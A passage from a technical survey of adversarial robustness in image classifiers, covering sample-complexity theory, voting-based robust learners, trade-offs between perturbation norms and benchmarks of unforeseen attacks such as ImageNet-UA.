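"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small changes that fool a network contain useful information. The researchers altered images so that a network saw a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. Many of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A second network trained on these images still classified ordinary images well, so the changes must have contained information that was useful beyond the first network. The researchers also tried to remove the non-robust features from a dataset. Ordinary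 training on the resulting dataset gave a network some robustness, while ordinary training on the original images did not.

Ilyas and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the notion of robustness that people choose and the geometry of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues independently reach the same conclusion from the Gaussian case. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the neighbourhood, and replacing an l-infinity ball with an l1 ball also changes which features a robust classifier may use.

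Later papers dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use such features and instead exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights. Both objections bear on how closely real networks resemble the Gaussian example, but they do not affect the example itself, where the weak coordinates are informative by construction.

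One can also look for robust features without training a classifier. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, link every two data points that lie within a chosen distance of each other. They then give each point a number, so that the numbers vary across the dataset but linked points have similar ones. (The numbers come from an eigenvector of a matrix that describes the links.)

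Suppose the data form two clusters, with points in the same cluster at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters at least 10ε apart. If the linking distance is 6ε, the method gives one number to each cluster. An attacker who moves every point by up to ε cannot change this, because points in the same cluster would then be at most 6ε apart and points in different clusters would be at least 8ε apart.

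Garg and colleagues also prove a limit on how robust any feature that varies across the dataset can be. In some cases, this means that if their own features are not robust, no others are. The links depend on the chosen distance, so a different distance can give different features. The method does not use labels, so the features it finds may be robust but irrelevant to the task.

### Why fitting the training data can fail

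The best classifier in the Gaussian example depends on the true averages, which a learner has to estimate from examples. The number of examples that is enough for any population depends on how flexible the learner's set of candidate rules is. Learning theorists usually measure this flexibility by the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

A set of rules *shatters* some inputs if, for every way of labelling them positive or negative, one of the rules gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the rules can shatter. For rules of the form "positive above a threshold t", d is 1, because a suitable threshold can give any single number either label, but no threshold makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative.

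In ordinary learning, a finite d is enough. If some rule in the set makes no errors, a learner can pick any rule that fits the training data. With about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, that rule's error on new inputs will probably be at most ε. The robust version of this method picks a rule with the fewest robust errors on the training data, and adversarial training approximates it.

Montasser and colleagues proved that the robust version can fail even when d is 1. A rough version of their argument uses 300 inputs whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. It defines one rule for every choice of 100 inputs, and that rule answers "positive" everywhere except at one point in each chosen input's neighbourhood. No two rules share an exception, so if one rule makes two points negative, no other rule makes just one of them negative. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

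Suppose that only 200 of the inputs ever occur, and that their label is always positive. One rule has all its exceptions near the other 100 inputs, so it has no robust error. A learner that has seen 100 examples can find a rule that is robust on all of them, but it does not know which of the unseen inputs can occur, and at least half of them can. On average, at least 50 exceptions of the rule it picks will lie near inputs that occur, so the average robust error is at least 25%. The rule's ordinary error is zero, because none of its exceptions is an original input.

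More examples would solve this problem, but they would not be enough for a larger version of it. Montasser and colleagues combined versions of every size into a single set of rules, still with d = 1. No fixed number of examples is enough to learn this set with any *proper* learner, meaning one that has to choose its answer from the set of rules.

An *improper* learner may return a predictor outside the given set of rules, such as a majority vote. In the example, a vote among any three different rules is right everywhere, since at most one of them is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that a more elaborate kind of voting works for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension and every neighbourhood function. But the number of examples their guarantee requires could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

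### Voting over models trained on subsamples

Two 2026 papers removed the exponential sample complexity with much simpler votes. Both assume that the learner knows the neighbourhood function. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) draws many random samples from the training data, finds a rule with the fewest robust errors on each, and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri form a random subset by keeping each training example with probability one half. In the exact version of their method, the vote includes the rules from all possible subsets.

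If some rule in the set has no robust error, about d/ε examples are enough for either method to reach a robust error of ε, whatever the neighbourhood function. No guarantee that covers every neighbourhood function can use fewer examples, because ordinary learning, where the attacker can do nothing, already needs that many.

Earlier bounds often grew with the size of the neighbourhood. According to Montasser, the previous bound for neighbourhoods with at most k members was about d log(k)/ε. The new bound drops the log k factor, which is about 223 for a review with 10^97 permitted misspellings.

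Hanneke and Shaeiri start with m training examples on which some rule has no robust error. They leave out each example in turn, take the vote on the other m − 1, and check whether it is right on the whole neighbourhood of the omitted example. They prove that this check fails for at most 60d examples by counting subsets of the training data in two ways.

1. For each failure i, choose one altered input zᵢ where the vote was wrong. Half of all subsets leave out example i, and at least half of the rules trained on those subsets must be wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a rule that is wrong there. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce rules that are wrong on at least q/5 of the chosen inputs.
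2. A set of rules with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of error patterns on q inputs, at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d (here e ≈ 2.718). Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 1 in 16(eq/d)^d of all subsets.
3. A rule trained on example i is right on all of its neighbourhood, including zᵢ. Every subset behind that pattern must then have left out the same q/5 or more examples. At most 1 in 2^(q/5) of all subsets do so.

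Comparing the last two steps gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

The left side grows much faster with q than the right side, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60d. The average robust error on a new example is therefore at most 60d/m. With d = 10, for instance, 12,000 examples guarantee an average robust error of at most 5%.

The calculation does not depend on the size of the neighbourhood, because the proof uses only one altered input for each failure. A single trained rule may be wrong somewhere in nearly every neighbourhood. But different rules tend to be wrong at different places, so the majority is usually right at any one altered input.

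### What remains expensive

The guarantee is relative to the best rule in the set, and a larger neighbourhood can make even that rule bad. In the Gaussian example, no number of examples brings the robust error below 3.6% for an l-infinity budget of 0.2. A higher limit also makes learning slower. If R is the robust error of the best rule, Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee for the extra error with m examples is, apart from a constant and a small term for confidence,

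√(R d / m) + d / m

By this formula, getting within one percentage point of the best rule takes about 100d examples if R is zero, but about 580d if R is 4%. Robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning with the same R, but enlarging the neighbourhoods often raises R.

Both methods also assume that the learner can find the rule with the fewest robust errors on any sample. Adversarial training may miss the worst inputs, and then the third step of the proof no longer holds.

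The number of training runs can also be an obstacle. Montasser's method needs a number of runs roughly proportional to the *dual VC dimension* d*, which is the VC dimension when rules and inputs swap roles. For linear classifiers, d* is about the same as d. In the worst case, d* is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10 and over two million for d = 20. The 2019 method needed on the order of m^d runs and had to do them in sequence, whereas the newer method can do its runs in parallel.

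Montasser also proved that some problems require d* runs of the training procedure. With fewer runs, a learner can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. In the proof, there are always two inputs with opposite correct labels that every trained rule treats alike, so the learner can only guess which is which. In ordinary learning, a vote among three trained rules is enough. The proof applies to learners that can use the training procedure only by running it and looking at the result.

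### Why some data still need more examples

The 2026 results seem to contradict *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). That paper also studies two Gaussian classes, but with D coordinates that are equally informative and much noisier. Each coordinate has a mean of magnitude about 1 and noise with a standard deviation of up to about D^(1/4). A single training example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, but robustness to l-infinity changes of size ε requires about ε²√D examples, and no learning method can do much better.

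A classifier needs the extra examples because the weights it learns from one example are mostly noise. This does little harm without an attacker, since the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates. But an l-infinity attacker can push every coordinate toward the wrong class, which makes the noise in the weights add up. Averaging m examples divides the noise by √m. The noise has to fall from D^(1/4) to about 1/ε, which requires about ε²√D examples. Bhagoji and colleagues later calculated the exact lowest error for every number of examples, closing a small gap between the upper and lower bounds of Schmidt and colleagues.

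The VC guarantee covers the hardest population for a given set of rules, while Schmidt and colleagues studied one particular kind, Gaussian data. Linear classifiers with D coordinates have a VC dimension of about D, so for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the guarantee requires thousands of examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian data require far fewer. Ordinary learning needs one example, and robust learning needs a number that grows with √D, which is about 55 for D = 3,072. The attacker makes the Gaussian data harder to learn, but not harder than the worst case for ordinary learning.

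The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. Schmidt and colleagues considered a second population in which every value is either −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for l-infinity robustness. But if the classifier first rounds each value to −1 or 1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. Rounding works like the spelling corrector in the spam filter, except that it makes every altered version identical to the original.

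Rounding should also help on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, and adding it to a network considerably reduced the number of training images needed. Success on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to other images. In the same paper, an adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% when they were unaltered.

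The best networks have since become much more accurate under attack, but overfitting to attacked training images is still a problem. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting over networks trained on random halves of the data might reduce it. Their theorem does not show that it would, because adversarial training only approximates the exact minimisation that the proof requires.

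## Protecting against several or unknown kinds of change

Learning by a vote over many trained rules still requires knowing the neighbourhood function in advance. Real attackers may use several kinds of change, including some that nobody considered during training, and training against one kind often does not protect against another. For example, Scionis and colleagues warn that a network resistant to changes spread across the whole image, as under l-infinity or l2, may be much weaker against the concentrated changes that l1 and l0 allow.

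### When protection against two norms conflicts

Tramèr and Boneh gave an early systematic account of protecting against several kinds of change in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). They proved that for some populations, a classifier that does well against one kind of change cannot do well against another.

The earlier Gaussian example shows why. Its strong coordinate averages 2 in class A and −2 in class B, and each of its hundred weak coordinates averages 0.2 or −0.2. Suppose an l-infinity attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.4, and an l1 attacker can make changes that add up to 4. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has a robust error of 5.5% against the l-infinity attacker, and one that sums the weak coordinates has the same error against the l1 attacker. But no classifier can have a robust error below 50% when averaged over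 the two attackers.

To see this, suppose an input's strong coordinate looks like class A and its weak coordinates look like class B. The l-infinity attacker can make this input from a member of class A by moving every weak coordinate by 0.4, and the l1 attacker can make it from a member of class B by moving the strong coordinate by 4. One of the attackers therefore succeeds whichever class the classifier chooses. The same is true with the classes swapped, so the two robust errors add up to at least 100%, which is the total for a classifier that ignores its input.

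Tramèr and Boneh's own version has a strong coordinate that is always 1 or −1 and matches the class with a fixed probability. They also prove a nearly as strong conflict between l-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts. Rotating or shifting the picture can hide the strong coordinate among the weak ones, so a classifier can no longer rely on it.

With smaller budgets, the conflict is only partial. If both budgets in the Gaussian example are halved, to 0.2 and 2, each specialised classifier has an error of 3.6% against the attacker it is designed for. A linear classifier that gives each weak coordinate 9% of the strong coordinate's weight has an error of about 9% against either attacker.

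### Unions of neighbourhoods

If an attacker can choose among k kinds of change, the neighbourhood is the *union* of the separate neighbourhoods:

N(x) = N₁(x) ∪ N₂(x) ∪ … ∪ Nₖ(x)

*Worst-case accuracy*, or union accuracy, is robust accuracy on this set. An input counts only if the classifier is right on every member of every part. *Average accuracy* is the mean of the robust accuracies on the separate parts. Suppose a classifier withstands l-infinity attacks on the first six of ten images and l1 attacks on the last six. Its average accuracy is 60%, but its worst-case accuracy is 20%, because only two images withstand both. Worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure when the attacker can choose the kind of change.

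The budgets determine how much each ball adds to the union. *S2O* (2026), which presents a training method, reports worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. The first is 2/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, and the second raises the l-infinity budget to 8/255 and the l2 budget to 1.5. In the first set, the l-infinity ball adds nothing because the l2 ball already contains it. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives an l2 size of 0.43, which is within the budget of 0.5.

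### Training on several kinds of change

The most direct defence is to attack each training image with every kind of change and train on the result with the highest loss. A second method is to train on all the results and minimise their average loss. Tramèr and Boneh tried both on CIFAR-10, with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255 and l1 changes of up to about 7.8. In a separate experiment, they combined l-infinity changes with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

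| Training | l-infinity and l1, worst case | l-infinity and l1, average | l-infinity and rotations, worst case | l-infinity and rotations, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Against l-infinity only | 16.4 | 44.9 | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| Against the other kind only | 53.1 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Average loss over both | 59.4 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| Worst of both | 61.1 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 |

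Training on both kinds of change is clearly better than training on one, but the resulting network does not match each specialist on its own kind. If it did, and all the errors fell on the same images, worst-case accuracy would be 66.2% in the first experiment and about 71% in the second. The networks trained on both kinds reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so much of the difficulty lies in generalising to new images. Combining two specialists in an ensemble does not avoid the problem, because the ensemble may be robust to neither kind.

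On MNIST, training against l-infinity, l1 and l2 changes together failed more badly. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks l-infinity changes because most pixels are black and the attacker cannot raise them far enough. An l1 or l2 attacker can raise a few pixels past the threshold, but the loss is flat below it, so gradient-based attacks have no slope to follow and don't find these changes. The network therefore looked robust to the attacks used in training, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

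An attacker may also mix kinds of change, for instance by using half of each budget on the same image. For a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded changes gives the attacker no advantage, since the shift in the score is at most a weighted average of the worst shifts that each change can cause alone. Neural networks behaved similarly, with a mix of l-infinity and l1 changes reducing the last network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l-infinity changes with rotations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A union does not include these mixtures unless someone adds them separately.

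Attacking each training image with every kind of change multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of kinds. Alternating between them, with one kind for each batch of images, takes less computation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduces MSD, which combines the norms within a single attack. At each step, MSD tries one move per norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

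*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) compares MSD with two newer methods. Its own method takes several networks from a curve through the space of possible weights and chooses among them for each input. The table gives worst-case accuracy, in percent, over l1, l2 and l-infinity.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 15.21 | 35.84 |
| ERMC | 15.86 | 37.52 |
| Robust CurveMoE | 18.23 | 39.65 |

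On CIFAR-100, the best of the three was 28.40% accurate under l1 attacks alone. More than a third of the images that withstood those attacks were therefore misclassified under l2 or l-infinity attacks.

A defender can also keep training a network on new kinds of change as they appear, an approach Talluri describes as *continual robust training*. A penalty based on the network's raw class scores helps it stay resistant to earlier attacks. Tests covered more than 100 combinations of attacks, but the method does not guarantee resistance to a kind the network has not yet encountered.

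Results get worse as the list of attacks grows. MultiRobustBench, which Talluri also describes, tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing. For leading CIFAR-10 networks, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case accuracy.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

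Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed testing models on attacks kept out of training. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has six such attacks. One is an l1 attack, and the others warp the image, alter its compressed JPEG form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises the details, such as the brightness of each snowflake, to cause a mistake.

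Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the benchmark compares each network with a specialist. For attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ accuracy(A, εₖ) / Σ best accuracy(A, εₖ)

The best accuracy is the highest that Kang and colleagues could reach by training a standard network against A itself. A score of 50 means that the tested network is half as accurate as the networks trained against A. The overall score is the mean of the scores for the six attacks.

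The next table shows some of the results on ImageNet-100. The l-infinity and l2 budgets are both in units of 1/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | l-infinity score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
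| l2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| l-infinity 16 and l2 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the l-infinity training budget from 8 to 16 improved the l-infinity score by 6.5 points but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by 4.7 points. A test that used only l-infinity attacks would have missed the decline. Lower standard accuracy does not explain it, because the network trained with an l2 budget of 4,800 had lower standard accuracy than any of the l-infinity networks and still scored 50.5 on unforeseen attacks.

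Training on l-infinity and l2 changes together took twice as much computation as training on l2 changes alone and gave almost no extra protection. Some methods helped without adversarial training. For example, AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised one network's score from 13.2 to 23.2.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) later expanded the benchmark under the same title. It now has 19 attacks, with eight for the main test and 11 for tuning defences. Each attack applies a function A to the image x and a list of settings δ, so its neighbourhood is

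N(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The overall score is the plain average of the accuracies under the eight main attacks. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are newer networks, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images.

| Network and training | Unaltered | l-infinity, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
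| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, l2 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Vision transformer, l-infinity 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

The two newer networks did well on average without adversarial training, although l-infinity attacks succeeded against ConvNeXt-V2 every time. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that norm-bounded robustness and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated but distinct. If an attacker can choose among the eight attacks, each network's accuracy is at most the figure in the last column, which is much lower than its average.

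Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as a stronger baseline than l-infinity training, but the evidence in the table is weak. The l2-trained ResNet-50 was 39.7% accurate under the JPEG attack, compared with 6.9% for the l-infinity version, but without that attack their average accuracies are 10.2% and 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, l2 training scored higher with the original images, but the two methods were nearly equal (51.2% and 51.5%) with a generated training set a thousand times larger.

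Several other choices helped on unseen kinds of change:

- PixMix, a method that mixes other pictures into the training images, raised the CIFAR-10 average from 37.3% to 45.1% when added to l-infinity training.
- Training on perceptual attacks raised the ImageNet-100 average from 22.6% to 26.2%. Penalising variation in the network's high-level features as well raised it to 29.5%.
- ConvNeXt-V2 averaged 19.1%, compared with 10.6% for a first-generation network of the same size that had neither its self-supervised pretraining nor its new normalisation layer.

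The benefit of training on a union of norms is less clear. Kaufmann and colleagues report that one such method raised the average on CIFAR-10 from 21.4% for the best single-norm network to 51.1%. But elsewhere they list an l2-trained network of the same architecture at 45.8%, so the gain may be closer to five points.

### Learning from an attacker who returns mistakes

Held-out attacks can reveal failures, but passing them does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied what robustness a learner can guarantee without being told the neighbourhood function N. Their learner can query a *perfect attack oracle* by submitting a classifier and a labelled example (x, y). The oracle either confirms that the classifier predicts y on all of N(x) or returns some z in N(x) that the classifier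 misclassifies.

One of their algorithms, CycleRobust, uses an *online learner*, a program that updates its rule after each mistake. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Submit the current rule and a training example to the oracle.
2. If the oracle returns a mistake z, give z and the label y to the online learner, which updates the rule.
3. Move to the next example, and keep cycling until the rule passes every example in a row.

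The *Littlestone dimension* L of a set of rules is the largest number of mistakes that the best online learner can be forced to make when some rule in the set fits all the data. If some rule in the set has no robust error, CycleRobust makes at most L updates, however large the neighbourhoods are. It needs about L/ε training examples to reach a robust error of ε, and roughly L queries for each example.

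A set of rules can be learned this way for every neighbourhood function exactly when L is finite. This condition is stricter than a finite VC dimension, which is enough when the learner knows N. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, but L is infinite if the threshold can be any real number. If there are only n possible thresholds, L is about log₂ n.

A version of their threshold example shows why the queries are necessary. Suppose the only natural inputs are 0, in class A, and 1,024, in class B. The attacker can move 0 to any whole number up to t, and 1,024 to any whole number above t, where t is an unknown whole number from 0 to 1,023. Only a rule that switches from A to B between t and t + 1 classifies both neighbourhoods correctly. Any other threshold has a robust error of at least 50%.

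The learner already knows both inputs and their labels, so more training data cannot help, and it has to find t by querying the oracle. Suppose it tries a rule that switches to B at 512 and asks about the input 0. If t is at least 512, the oracle can return 512 as a mistake, which tells the learner nothing more about t. If t is below 512, the oracle confirms the rule. With answers like these, each query at best halves the remaining possibilities, so a learner needs ten queries to be certain which of the 1,024 is correct, whereas one who knew N would need none. Montasser and colleagues prove a general lower bound of ½ log₂(n − 1) queries for n thresholds, which is about five here.

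They had first combined an oracle with an online learner in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020). The 2021 paper adds a second algorithm whose sample size depends on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension instead of L, but the number of queries it makes could grow exponentially with both dimensions. With the voting method that Montasser published in 2026, the number of queries grows polynomially with both dimensions, though it is still multiplied by L.

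The oracle approach makes it easy to combine kinds of change. To cover a union, the learner queries a separate oracle for each part and stops at the first mistake. A perfect oracle is hard to build, since even a strong gradient attack can miss mistakes. If an imperfect attacker serves as the oracle, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same attacker, and only if it does not adapt.

Montasser and colleagues also consider a learner that monitors a deployed model and updates it after each successful attack, using the altered input and its correct label. If some rule in the set has no robust error, at most L attacks can succeed, even if the attacker adapts. This bound can be very large for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, which guarantees only that L is at most 32 million.

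### Tolerance about the exact budget

Sometimes a defender knows the kind of change but not the exact budget. *Tolerant* robust learning compares the learner's robust error on a ball of radius r with the best rule's robust error on a larger ball of radius (1 + γ)r. With r = 8/255 and γ = 0.25, a learner succeeds if its robust error at 8/255 is not much higher than the best rule's at 10/255. This relaxation is reasonable when there is no clear reason to set the budget at 8/255 rather than 10/255.

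Earlier methods for this problem were complicated or needed extra assumptions. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give a two-step method for the case where some rule has no robust error on the larger ball. The learner first picks a rule with the fewest robust errors on the training data, measured over the larger ball. It then classifies a new input by taking the majority answer of that rule over a small ball of radius γr around the input.

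The second step removes the isolated mistakes that can ruin the robust accuracy of a single trained rule. The smoothed classifier is wrong at an input in N(x) only if the original rule is wrong on at least half of the small ball around that input, and this small ball lies inside the larger ball around x.

In p dimensions, the small ball fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of the larger one. Detecting a mistake of that size takes a number of examples proportional to

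d ( log d + p log(1 + 1/γ) ) / ε

where d is the VC dimension. For CIFAR-10 images with γ = 0.25, the second term in the bracket is almost 5,000. Montasser's voting method needs only about d/ε examples and no tolerance, so tolerance is no longer necessary for learning from few examples. The method of Ashtiani and colleagues still has the advantage of training one rule instead of many. Its guarantee covers uncertainty about the radius, but the learner must still know how to measure distance.

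### Does naming a neighbourhood invite overfitting?

Carlini and colleagues require every defence to state what the attacker may do, because nobody can refute a claim that leaves this open. Ashtiani and colleagues call the focus on one kind of change a major drawback of the standard theory, since a learner cannot realistically know which kind to expect. The l-infinity results of Kang and colleagues support this concern, because beyond a certain budget, better scores against l-infinity changes came with worse scores against other kinds.

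The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about claims and the other is mostly about training. A claim of robustness to unforeseen attacks also needs a stated set of tests. ImageNet-UA specifies its attacks and their sizes, and its rules only forbid training on them. Once the attacks are public, researchers can still choose among defences by their benchmark scores, so defences can overfit to this benchmark too.

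Whether it is a fault to fit a defence to one named neighbourhood depends on how well the defender knows the attacker. If a printer can add only a certain kind of noise to a ballot, a defence that works only against that noise may be enough. A defender who expects new kinds of change should keep some kinds out of both training and tuning, and report accuracy on each kind separately. Leaving the neighbourhood unnamed would not help either defender. When two kinds of change conflict, as in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, a model that resists one has to be vulnerable to the other, and its users need to know which kind it resists.
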